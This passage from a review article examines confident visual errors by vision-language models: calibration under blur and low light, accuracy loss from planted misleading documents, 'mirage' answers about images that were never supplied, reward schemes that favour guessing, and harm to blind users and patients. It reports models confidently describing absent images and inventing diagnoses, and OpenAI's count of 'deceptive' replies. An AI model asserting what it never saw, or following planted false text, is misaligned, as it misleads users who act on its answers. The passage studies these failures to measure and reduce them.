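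### Ordinary faults in phone photographs

Many common faults leave enough information in the image for a model to answer correctly. In July 2026, Ferdous ran the food-photograph test from the first section on Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, another small open model, applying each of the six phone-camera faults at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B still answered 87% to 100% of the four-option questions correctly under every fault except low light.

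Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy was 99% at half brightness and 92% at 30% brightness, but fell to 22% at 15% brightness with added noise. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% on the original photographs to 42%. Over the same range, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence dropped by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06.

Ferdous argues that small models contain useful information about their own errors but do not express it in words. The evidence comes from milder faults, where the AUROC of Qwen2-VL-2B's token probability was mostly above 0.9. Some of those figures are based on very few errors. On the original photographs the model made only one mistake in 100, so the AUROC of 0.92 shows only where that one wrong answer ranked. In severe low light, which produced many errors, the AUROC was 0.62 for Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.54 for SmolVLM, and neither was clearly different from guessing. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated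 confidence did no worse in that condition, with an AUROC of 0.68.

Recalibrating on clear photographs made the model's overconfidence in low light worse. Ferdous tried temperature scaling, which rescales confidence scores using a single number, and fitted that number on clear photographs. The expected calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clear photographs but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. The error probably rose because the model was slightly underconfident on clear photographs, so the correction raised all its scores, including the low-light scores that were already far too high.

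The questions in this study included no option to decline, so the study gives no abstention rate. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. Fauzan and Surya recommend this too, and suggest a separate estimate of visibility. Neither study tested such a check.

### A compressed model with confidence near 1

Confidence can be close to its maximum even on clear images, which leaves little room to see whether it responds to damage. In March 2026, Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that stores its weights in 4 bits each so that it can run on smaller devices. The model gave short answers to 2,000 questions about clear photographs. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for an answer of T tokens is

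c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Every answer had a confidence score of at least 0.9, and the average was 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. The expected calibration error was 0.443, almost exactly the gap between average confidence and accuracy. SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, had lower accuracy (47.8%) but a lower calibration error (0.228), and its confidence scores were spread over most of the scale.

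Erol describes the larger model's confidence as constant and concludes that it is useless for deciding which answers to accept. A threshold of 0.9 would accept every answer, but the scores might still help separate right answers from wrong ones if, for example, right answers scored 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998. Erol reports calibration error but not AUROC, which would measure this. The scoring may also have understated accuracy because it compared text strings, so it would have marked "sofa" wrong if the reference answer was "couch".

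Erol's blur experiment used 100 photographs that both models had handled correctly. Under a mild blur, each model got 97 right. Erol measured only accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether confidence fell with blur. The uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost no accuracy under the same blur, but a difference of three photographs is too small to attribute to compression.

### Blur combined with misleading text

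Many systems add retrieved documents to the prompt, such as a product page or a caption from a similar picture. If the image is unclear, the model may take its answer from the text, which is sensible when the text is right. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tested what happens when the text is wrong, using 2,000 questions about objects, colours and positions. The models were LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, all run in 4-bit form, and a small LLaVA model with 0.5 billion parameters.

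With a clear image and a correct caption, the models got between 92.5% and 94.2% right. The researchers then added misleading documents, each a copy of the correct caption with the key word replaced by a similar one. They also applied a heavy Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 16 pixels on images measuring 640 pixels on the longer side.

| Model | Clear image, correct caption | Heavy blur, correct caption | Clear image, 20 misleading documents added |
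|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 93% | 97% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94% | 97% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 94% | 95% | 28% |
| LLaVA 0.5B | 93% | 95% | 20% |

Blur alone did not reduce accuracy when the caption was correct, because the caption contained the answer. Basavaraj and Chandel report that blur and misleading documents together reduced accuracy by 17 to 43 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. This implies that accuracy in the combined condition was about 5% to 10%. Copying the answer from one of the 21 documents at random would give about 5%.

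The researchers also checked how much weight each model gave to the image and the text. They used the same addition of log-odds as the knife example in the first section. For each question, they measured the log-odds L of one answer against another with the image alone, with the text and a grey image, with both, and with neither (L₀). They then estimated the two weights in

L(both) − L₀ = w_image × [L(image) − L₀] + w_text × [L(text) − L₀]

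If the two sources are independent, an ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave the image 0.63 and the text 0.78, so it relied too much on text relative to what it could get from the image. InternVL3-8B had the opposite bias, with 0.90 for the image and 0.61 for the text, and Qwen2-VL-7B was nearly balanced. This method does not penalise a model for relying on text when it cannot read the image, since the image then contributes little evidence.

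Confidence was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 0.16 and 0.30 when results for blur, misleading documents and direct contradictions were pooled. The pooled figure does not isolate the effect of blur or show how much of the error was overconfidence.

Asking each question again without the document helped detect wrong answers in some cases. When the document contradicted the image, LLaVA-1.6-7B answered 32% of the questions correctly. Accepting only answers that stayed the same without the document raised accuracy to 81%, but only 39% of the questions had an accepted answer. When the image was heavily blurred and the caption was correct, the same rule rejected the models' answers to about half the questions, and most of those answers were correct.

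Larger commercial models can also follow false text. On 500 of the questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 96.8% to 60.2% when the document contradicted the image.

### How often do models describe an image that is not there?

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, uses "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that the model never received. The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including medical scans, handwriting, birds and satellite pictures. One asked, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions without images to versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

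Confidence here refers to the tone of a reply. GPT-5 judged each reply and counted it as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. With no extra instructions, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The details were specific and often incompatible. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, for example, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

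Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Developers often use instructions like this to improve answers about real images. The researchers also found that models noticed the missing image more often in consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage.

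OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 by removing every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the older o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same results and specifies that the GPT-5 figure is for the version with extended reasoning.

The 9% may look inconsistent with the Stanford average of over 60%, but the tests differ in several ways.

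- **Training:** OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content, including questions about absent images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The CharXiv test closely resembles that training.
- **Questions:** CharXiv asks about charts, while the Stanford questions cover 20 subjects. A model may notice a missing chart more reliably than a missing photograph of a bird.
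- **Models:** The Stanford figure averages over several companies' models, including versions with little or no reasoning before the answer.
- **Scoring:** OpenAI counted "deceptive" responses, meaning those that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. A reply that refused for some other reason could therefore count as a mirage.

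No single experiment has separated these explanations. But the fall from 86.7% to 9% suggests that training can greatly reduce the problem, at least for requests similar to those used in training. The Stanford prompt experiments show that a low rate under one prompt does not guarantee a low rate under another.

The grey-image test by Fauzan and Surya shows the same dependence on format in small models. Each of the five models declined to answer at least 85% of the questions about a blank picture when the choices were four objects and "too unclear", but four of them declined 3% or fewer when the questions were yes-or-no. However, a blank picture is a different input from a missing one, and the Stanford questions were open-ended with no option to decline.

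### Invented diagnoses

Mirages in medical prompts were biased towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without supplying the image. They did this for chest X-rays, brain scans, heart traces (ECGs), tissue slides and skin moles, repeating each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most frequent individual results, but diseases were more common in total. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

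The prompts' wording probably contributed to this. Each said there was one attachment and asked "what is your final diagnosis?", which implies there is something to diagnose. The experiment also used only one model. It shows that a missing image can lead to an alarming medical answer, but not how often this would happen with ordinary requests from patients or doctors.

### Right answers without the image

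A mirage can still lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. They define a mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images or videos were removed.

This ratio exaggerates how much the models could work out from text, because it counts lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, a ratio of 71%. Random guessing would score about 20%. Counting only the accuracy above that level, GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its score without images. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same correction lowers the ratio from 47% to 25%.

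Asadi and colleagues also state that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them, but by their own counts this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. It scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. Still, these no-image scores are all well above chance, so models can get some answers from the question text alone.

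In a further experiment, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the images. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model had no access to the X-rays, its score must come from patterns in the questions and answer options.

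When Asadi and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-5.1's instructions explaining that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess, the model's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 did better without the added sentence in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

The researchers suggest that the model has two ways of working and uses hidden patterns in the questions more fully when it behaves as if an image were present. If so, developers who ask a model to guess will underestimate how many benchmark questions it can answer without the image. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiment used one model, and the added sentence also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the answers in other ways.

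### Removing questions that do not need the image

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make benchmark comparisons depend more on vision. The tester runs every model without images, removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. The procedure removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of the three benchmarks the researchers applied it to.

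| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
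| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro after cleaning. The gap between them was then two points or less on both benchmarks, so the swap is weak evidence that either model interprets images better.

Cleaning also removes questions that do need the image, because models sometimes guess the answer by luck. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). By design, the models' text-based guesses are wrong on all the questions that remain. This puts a model at a disadvantage if it combines the image with its expectations, as a person would, and may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance (20%) on the cleaned MicroVQA.

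Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are only relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning. They also recommend reporting the difference between a model's scores with and without images, which keeps all the questions and directly measures how much the images helped.

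## Why does the model fill the gap with a guess?

A model has to produce a next word even when the image does not determine what it should be. In the knife example, the language prior supplied the answer. A model can also mistake ambiguous pixels for an object that isn't there, and its training and benchmarks may favour a guess over "I cannot tell". Most of the evidence on the prior and on misread pixels comes from open models describing ordinary photographs, so it may not fully apply to badly degraded images.

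### Reliance on the image falls as a caption grows

One way to measure how much a model relies on an image is to remove the image and see how far the next-word probabilities change. In 2024, Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, did this for captions by LLaVA. At each step they compared two distributions: p, which the model computes from the image and the text so far, and q, which it computes from the text alone. Their main measure was the Hellinger distance:

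H(p, q) = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. In the knife example, the clear photograph lowered the probability of "yes" from 90% to 14%, which gives a distance of 0.59. The dark one lowered it only to 87%, which gives 0.03.

Favero and colleagues studied captions generated for photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. As the captions grew longer, the average distance between the model's predictions with and without the image fell, and hallucinated objects became more frequent. They concluded that the image's influence fades and the language prior takes over, and they designed M3ID, a decoding method that strengthens the image's influence as the text grows.

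A low distance is not always a bad sign, as Favero and colleagues point out. After "peanut", the word "butter" is easy to predict without the image. Once a caption mentions a kitchen, the text carries some of the visual information. The measure also can't distinguish a model that neglects a clear image from one that received a dark image, because the distance is small in both cases. The researchers counted the false objects at each position without dividing by the number of objects mentioned there, so a caption that lists more objects towards the end would show a rise in false objects even if its error rate stayed the same.

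### Less to describe, earlier hallucinations

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, also found that hallucinations cluster late in captions, but they doubted that length itself was the cause. They recorded where false objects appeared in captions that three open models from 2023 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4) wrote for 500 COCO photographs. Then they either cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area, or added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for other details. Each change moved hallucinations towards the start of the caption.

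Their explanation is that the model tries to give a full description without repeating itself. After naming what it recognises, it fills the remaining space with objects that suit the scene. The cropping result supports this better than the prompt result does. Adding sentences to the prompt puts more text before the caption, so the fading influence that Favero and colleagues describe would predict the same shift. Cropping adds no text and only leaves less to name. A dark or blurred photograph also leaves less to name, so it may have a similar effect, although blurring and cropping remove different kinds of information.

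The same false objects often recurred. Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts to get descriptions of each image, and only about 30% of the hallucinations involved an object that appeared under just one prompt. A check that looks for disagreement between answers to reworded requests will therefore miss some of these errors.

Length still predicts hallucination in some newer models. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on chest X-rays and found that length alone separated answers containing a hallucination from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.78. This is partly because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing one, 23% of five-sentence answers and 64% of twenty-sentence answers would contain at least one. For short answers to targeted questions, the AUROC was 0.45, so length did not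 help identify hallucinations. A short answer can still be a hallucination, since the prior can determine a one-word reply as easily as the end of a long caption.

### The masking test

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, including the image vectors, when it computes the next one. In each layer the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A common explanation of hallucination is that the image receives too little of this weight. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Same Attention, Different Truths* by having LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs. In layers 20 to 27 of the model's 32, where object words draw most heavily on the image, the model gave the image about the same total weight whether the object it named was real or hallucinated. The paper's supplement reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B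 and Qwen2-VL-7B.

The researchers then checked whether the region with the most attention had caused the false word.

1. For each hallucinated object, they found the few image patches with the highest average attention in those layers.
2. They covered those patches.
3. They had the model describe the image again.
4. They checked whether the false object was still in the description.

If the model stops mentioning an invented object once the image region with the most attention is hidden, Wang and colleagues call the error a visual uncertainty hallucination, meaning that the model read the object into unclear pixels. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped mentioning a handbag when the folds of clothing and small patches of shadow it had drawn on were covered. If the model still mentions the object, they call the error a contextual prior hallucination. In one kitchen image, a model kept mentioning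 a microwave it had invented after the researchers hid the region with the most attention. Across the 500 images, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced about twice as many visual uncertainty hallucinations as contextual prior ones.

This division is approximate. The model writes a new caption each time, and a small change to the image can lead to a very different one. In one example from the supplement, covering the patches removed a false bicycle, but the new caption also left out a parked car that the original had mentioned. Covering the same number of randomly chosen patches would show how often a false object disappears only because the caption was rewritten. A false object may also remain because another ambiguous region supports it, rather than because the context produced it.

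The two causes can also work together. A model probably mistakes a shadow beside a woman on a pavement for a handbag rather than a bucket because handbags are common in such scenes. The ratio probably varies with the images, since blurred photographs would contain many more ambiguous patches.

### Why strong attention does not prove support

An attention weight measures how much the model draws on a region, but not what information the region contributes. To estimate that information, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which passes the model's internal vector for an image patch through the final step that normally turns a vector into word scores. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the region it drew on gave word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it mentioned a handbag that wasn't there, the region gave "bottle", and when it mentioned a microwave that wasn't there,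 the region gave "vent".

A heat map that highlights part of a kitchen as the model writes "microwave" is not evidence that a microwave is there. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to attend to some part of the image before it names any object, even when the context has already determined the word.

They also used the mismatch between word and region to detect hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. This gave a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%, compared with 65% and 72% for a method based on the amount of attention in earlier layers.

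How attention is spread over the image may still be informative. Zheng and colleagues report that attention is scattered for false objects and concentrated for real ones, and *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* found that a score based on spread separated the two groups better than token probability did. This is compatible with equal total attention, because the same total can fall on one region or on twenty. But Wang and colleagues describe attention for false objects as converging on specific regions. That is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' result, since some of the findings in both studies come from the same model.

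### Real objects often remain among the candidates

When a model names a false object, it usually also assigns some probability to objects that are in the image. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, examined 190 steps at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B named a false object in a caption. Excluding the chosen word, at least one real object was among the 50 most probable tokens in 63.2% of cases and among the top 500 in 95.8%. The top 500 make up only 0.3% of the model's 151,665-token vocabulary.

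Decoding-time methods can make use of this by raising the score of a word that is already a plausible candidate. How well this works depends on whether the image helps identify the right candidate. Cho and Kim tested this by removing the image and feeding the model the same caption again. At each step, they took the probabilities for a list of object names, rescaled them to add up to 100%, and compared the most probable object that was in the image with the most probable one that was not.

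| Steps | Image | Real object | Absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88,706 tokens | Present | 24.5% | 20.2% |
| | Removed | 21.8% | 22.7% |
| 190 false-object steps | Present | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| | Removed | 30.3% | 35.2% |

On average over all tokens, removing the image moves absent objects ahead of present ones. At the steps where the model named a false object, the absent object leads with or without the image. It has to lead when the image is present, because those are the steps where the model chose it. But removing the image hardly changes the gap, and a paired test found no significant effect (p = 0.95).

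Cho and Kim see the real objects among the candidates as a sign that the model keeps the right visual information even when it hallucinates. The table supports this for captions as a whole, but much less for the steps that need correcting. At those steps, the leading real object had an average probability of 30% even without the image. Some of these objects may be candidates only because they are common words that fit the sentence.

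### When amplifying the image can help

Many decoding-time methods amplify whatever effect the image has on the scores. The knife example shows when this could work. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes a prior of +2.2 in log-odds for "there is a knife" and a method that triples the image's contribution.

| Photograph | Image's contribution | Normal probability of "yes" | Probability after tripling |
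|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, but the model underuses it | −1 | 77% | 31% |
| Dark and blurred | −0.3 | 87% | 79% |
| None | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Tripling the photograph's contribution corrects the answer when the photograph is clear but the model underuses it. For the dark photograph, the method would have to multiply the contribution by more than seven to change the answer, and it would magnify any misreading of the image by the same factor. The method has no effect when there is no photograph, because there is no contribution to multiply.

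Amplification can also make an error worse. If a shadow contributes +0.5 towards "handbag", tripling it gives +1.5 and makes the model more confident in the false object. This is a particular concern for the visual uncertainty hallucinations in the masking test, because their misleading evidence comes from the image. Similarly, Cho and Kim acknowledge that their own decoding method cannot correct errors that come from the model's training data, particularly when the visual evidence is insufficient.

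### Scoring that rewards a guess

When the image cannot settle the question, the best reply is usually to say so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model has a 40% chance of correctly reading the dose on a blurred medicine label, it would average 0.4 points by guessing and none by declining. Guessing gives the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

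Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks for language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that guesses has an advantage. POPE also favors guessing, because the correct answer is always "yes" or "no".

The researchers propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a guess has probability p of being right, its average score is then

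p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Guessing has a positive expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing the dose with a 0.4 chance of being right would average 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. Declining is better because it scores zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, demonstrated the conflict with 4,326 factual questions in text. They had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer each question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors for every model but also reduced the number of right answers. A developer who adopted this safeguard would therefore lose points on a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

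Training experiments provide more direct evidence that such rewards change a model's behaviour. In *TruthRL* (2025), text models penalised equally for declining to answer and for answering wrongly soon almost stopped declining, while models given a neutral score for declining continued to do it. *KARL* (2026) also found that right-or-wrong rewards stopped text models from declining while improving their accuracy. However, it reports that a fixed three-level reward could lead a model to decline far too often early in training and never recover.

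### Is there evidence of this incentive in vision-language models?

Vision-language models often answer a question that they can identify as unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces a test that pairs unedited photographs with questions, half of which have no answer in the image. Given only the image and the question, eight open models declined to answer 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three commercial models declined 16.3%. When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the commercial models 94.9%.

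Some of that improvement came from the models rejecting more questions overall. The commercial models also labelled 32% of the answerable questions as unanswerable, whereas they had declined only 2% of them when answering directly. Still, their overall accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 57% to 82%. The low rates of declining may also overstate the problem in ordinary use, because He and Chen removed questions whose wording revealed whether they had an answer.

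Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal state contained information about whether a question was answerable, even when the model went on to answer. A score computed from that state just before the reply separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. He and Chen suggest that training rewards answers so heavily that this information fails to affect the reply. This is a hypothesis, because they did not compare models trained with different rewards for declining to answer.

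*HumblePRM* (2026) varied the reward used to train a vision-language model, then measured how often the model declined to answer 931 questions about ambiguous images and cited insufficient visual evidence. The original model did so 48.7% of the time. Training that rewarded only the final outcome left the rate almost unchanged at 48.3%, while rewarding individual reasoning steps raised it to 61.6%. The type of reward therefore matters for images too, but the outcome reward did not reduce abstention as the right-or-wrong rewards did in the text experiments.

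A change in reward may also explain why GPT-5 gave fewer confident answers about missing images than o3, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the reward.

The incentive explains a confident tone better than it explains a high token probability. A correct guess scores the same whether the model gave it a probability of 40% or 99%, and hedging adds nothing to the score. The language prior can produce a high probability without that incentive, as it did for the knife.

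## Where do confident visual errors do harm?

A false description does harm when someone acts on it. Usually the image is poor, the model makes a false statement without expressing doubt, a person or program accepts it, and a decision follows. Few studies cover all four steps. Some studies record incidents in which people received false answers in everyday use. Others test a model's answers, or people's reactions to them, under controlled conditions. Other papers only assert that errors could cause harm and then measure something else, usually a benchmark score.

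### Descriptions for blind users

A blind person can't see whether a photograph is blurred before sending it or compare the answer with the picture afterwards. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind or low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tracked their use of it for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then answered questions about it. About 92% of the descriptions contained no hallucination, but the answers to questions were much less reliable.

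| Answer | All questions (549) | Questions about text (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 63% | 41% |
| Wholly or partly false | 22% | 35% |
| Refusal | 11% | 18% |
| Question ignored or technical failure | 4% | 6% |

When the app misread text, the error was often small and plausible, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg on a medicine label. When the text was unreadable, the app still gave confident-sounding answers. The table covers only questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photograph, so it leaves out cases where the picture was too blurred or badly framed to provide an answer.

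Some of these errors had consequences. The app gave one participant the wrong seat number on a plane, which caused confusion during boarding. When another asked whether a cheese had blue mould, the app said it had none, but a friend nearby saw the mould. The misread medicine doses are more alarming, but they are not evidence that anyone took the wrong amount. The researchers had also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

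Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came after someone discovered an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. Unnoticed errors would not lower the rating, so it is a poor measure of accuracy.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on image quality in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. They tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products that blind people had taken. The best model, GPT-4.1, was right for 98% of the good photographs and 75% of those with faults such as blur, bad framing or rotation. When a photograph had several faults, accuracy fell to 69%. These figures don't show how many wrong answers came with a warning. The researchers also cite an earlier analysis of 265 photographs of medicine packages, of which only 46% were legible.

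The obvious way to check a model's answer is to ask a sighted person, but that can mean giving up privacy. More than half of the 86 blind and low-vision people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed preferred to use only AI when privacy mattered most.

### Medical images

Several companies and research groups have built models that draft a report from an X-ray. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients. Three radiologists rated the models' reports and the hospital's original ones without knowing which was which. The percentages below are shares of all their ratings.

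| Source of report | Hallucination | Unacceptable miss that matters clinically | Usable with minor edits at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 71.4% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% |

"Hallucination" here means only information that no single frontal X-ray could provide, such as a comparison with an earlier image. The first column therefore leaves out many statements that the image did not support. For example, MedVersa reported a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) that the patient did not have, and this counted as an ordinary false positive.

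The results also show why a model's error rate should be compared with that of human readers. The commercial model AIRead did better than the original reports, many of which trainee doctors had written. One of the study's authors is affiliated with AIRead's maker. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a larger chest X-ray study with a closer result. Evaluators accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and the rates of missed findings were 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively.

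*Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* (Brand, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 dermatologists with four free general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 at diagnosing nail disease from 20 photographs. The dermatologists' first diagnosis was right 70.6% of the time, and the models' 25%. Several models suggested antifungal treatment for melanoma under the nail or for other tumours, and a patient who followed that advice might see a dermatologist too late. These errors gave false reassurance, whereas the diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues obtained without any image leaned towards disease. The researchers in the nail study used publicly available pictures, so no patient acted on the models' advice. They also altered the pictures so that the models would not recognise them, which may have lowered the models' accuracy more than the dermatologists'.

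### Do doctors catch the errors?

A doctor who reviews a model's answer may still accept a wrong one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

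The suggestions in that experiment were simulated and gave only a category. The review found no studies that tested whether fluent, assured language makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads experts, but it does not measure the effect of a confident tone.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone, and the others saw real GPT-4 output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The other two produced no clear improvement.

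When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same answer in 25% to 31% of cases when they saw a single diagnosis and 30% when they saw its reasoning. When they saw a ranked list, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, so listing alternatives did not weaken trust in the first one here. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. The percentages also include cases where radiologists would have made the same mistake without GPT-4.

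Supporting citations can also make people more likely to accept a model's wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), written advice from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians who had been right on their own resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one.

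### What clinicians report, and what papers assert

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a survey with 70 complete responses, in which 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% considered them capable of harming patients. The paper calls the respondents clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians; 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts.

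Neither percentage can come from 70 answers, since 64 out of 70 is 91.4% and 65 is 92.9%, so some people must have skipped those questions. The second figure matches the 50 out of 59 respondents who rated the impact of hallucinations above "no impact" on a five-point scale. If that is its source, it is weaker evidence than it appears, because 22 of the 50 chose "low" and only seven chose "high" or "very high". The survey also provides little evidence about images. Respondents mentioned literature reviews most often, and the paper's tests of models used mostly text.

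Papers that propose new methods often claim more than their experiments show. For example, in *VGS-Decoding*, Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026) warn that hallucinations could lead to misdiagnosis and describe their decoding method as practical for clinical deployment. They tested it on two collections of medical questions, with no doctors or patients involved. At the default setting, the best of their three models scored 64.5 out of 100 on one collection and 57.9 on the other. Higher scores are useful evidence about the method, but they do not show that it prevents misdiagnosis.

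*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes an early check of 22 cases that found incorrect or unsupported content in 13 and omissions of major findings in 15. The paper calls for a study with at least two radiologists, who do not know the source of each report, before anyone makes clinical claims for the method.

### Driving and robots

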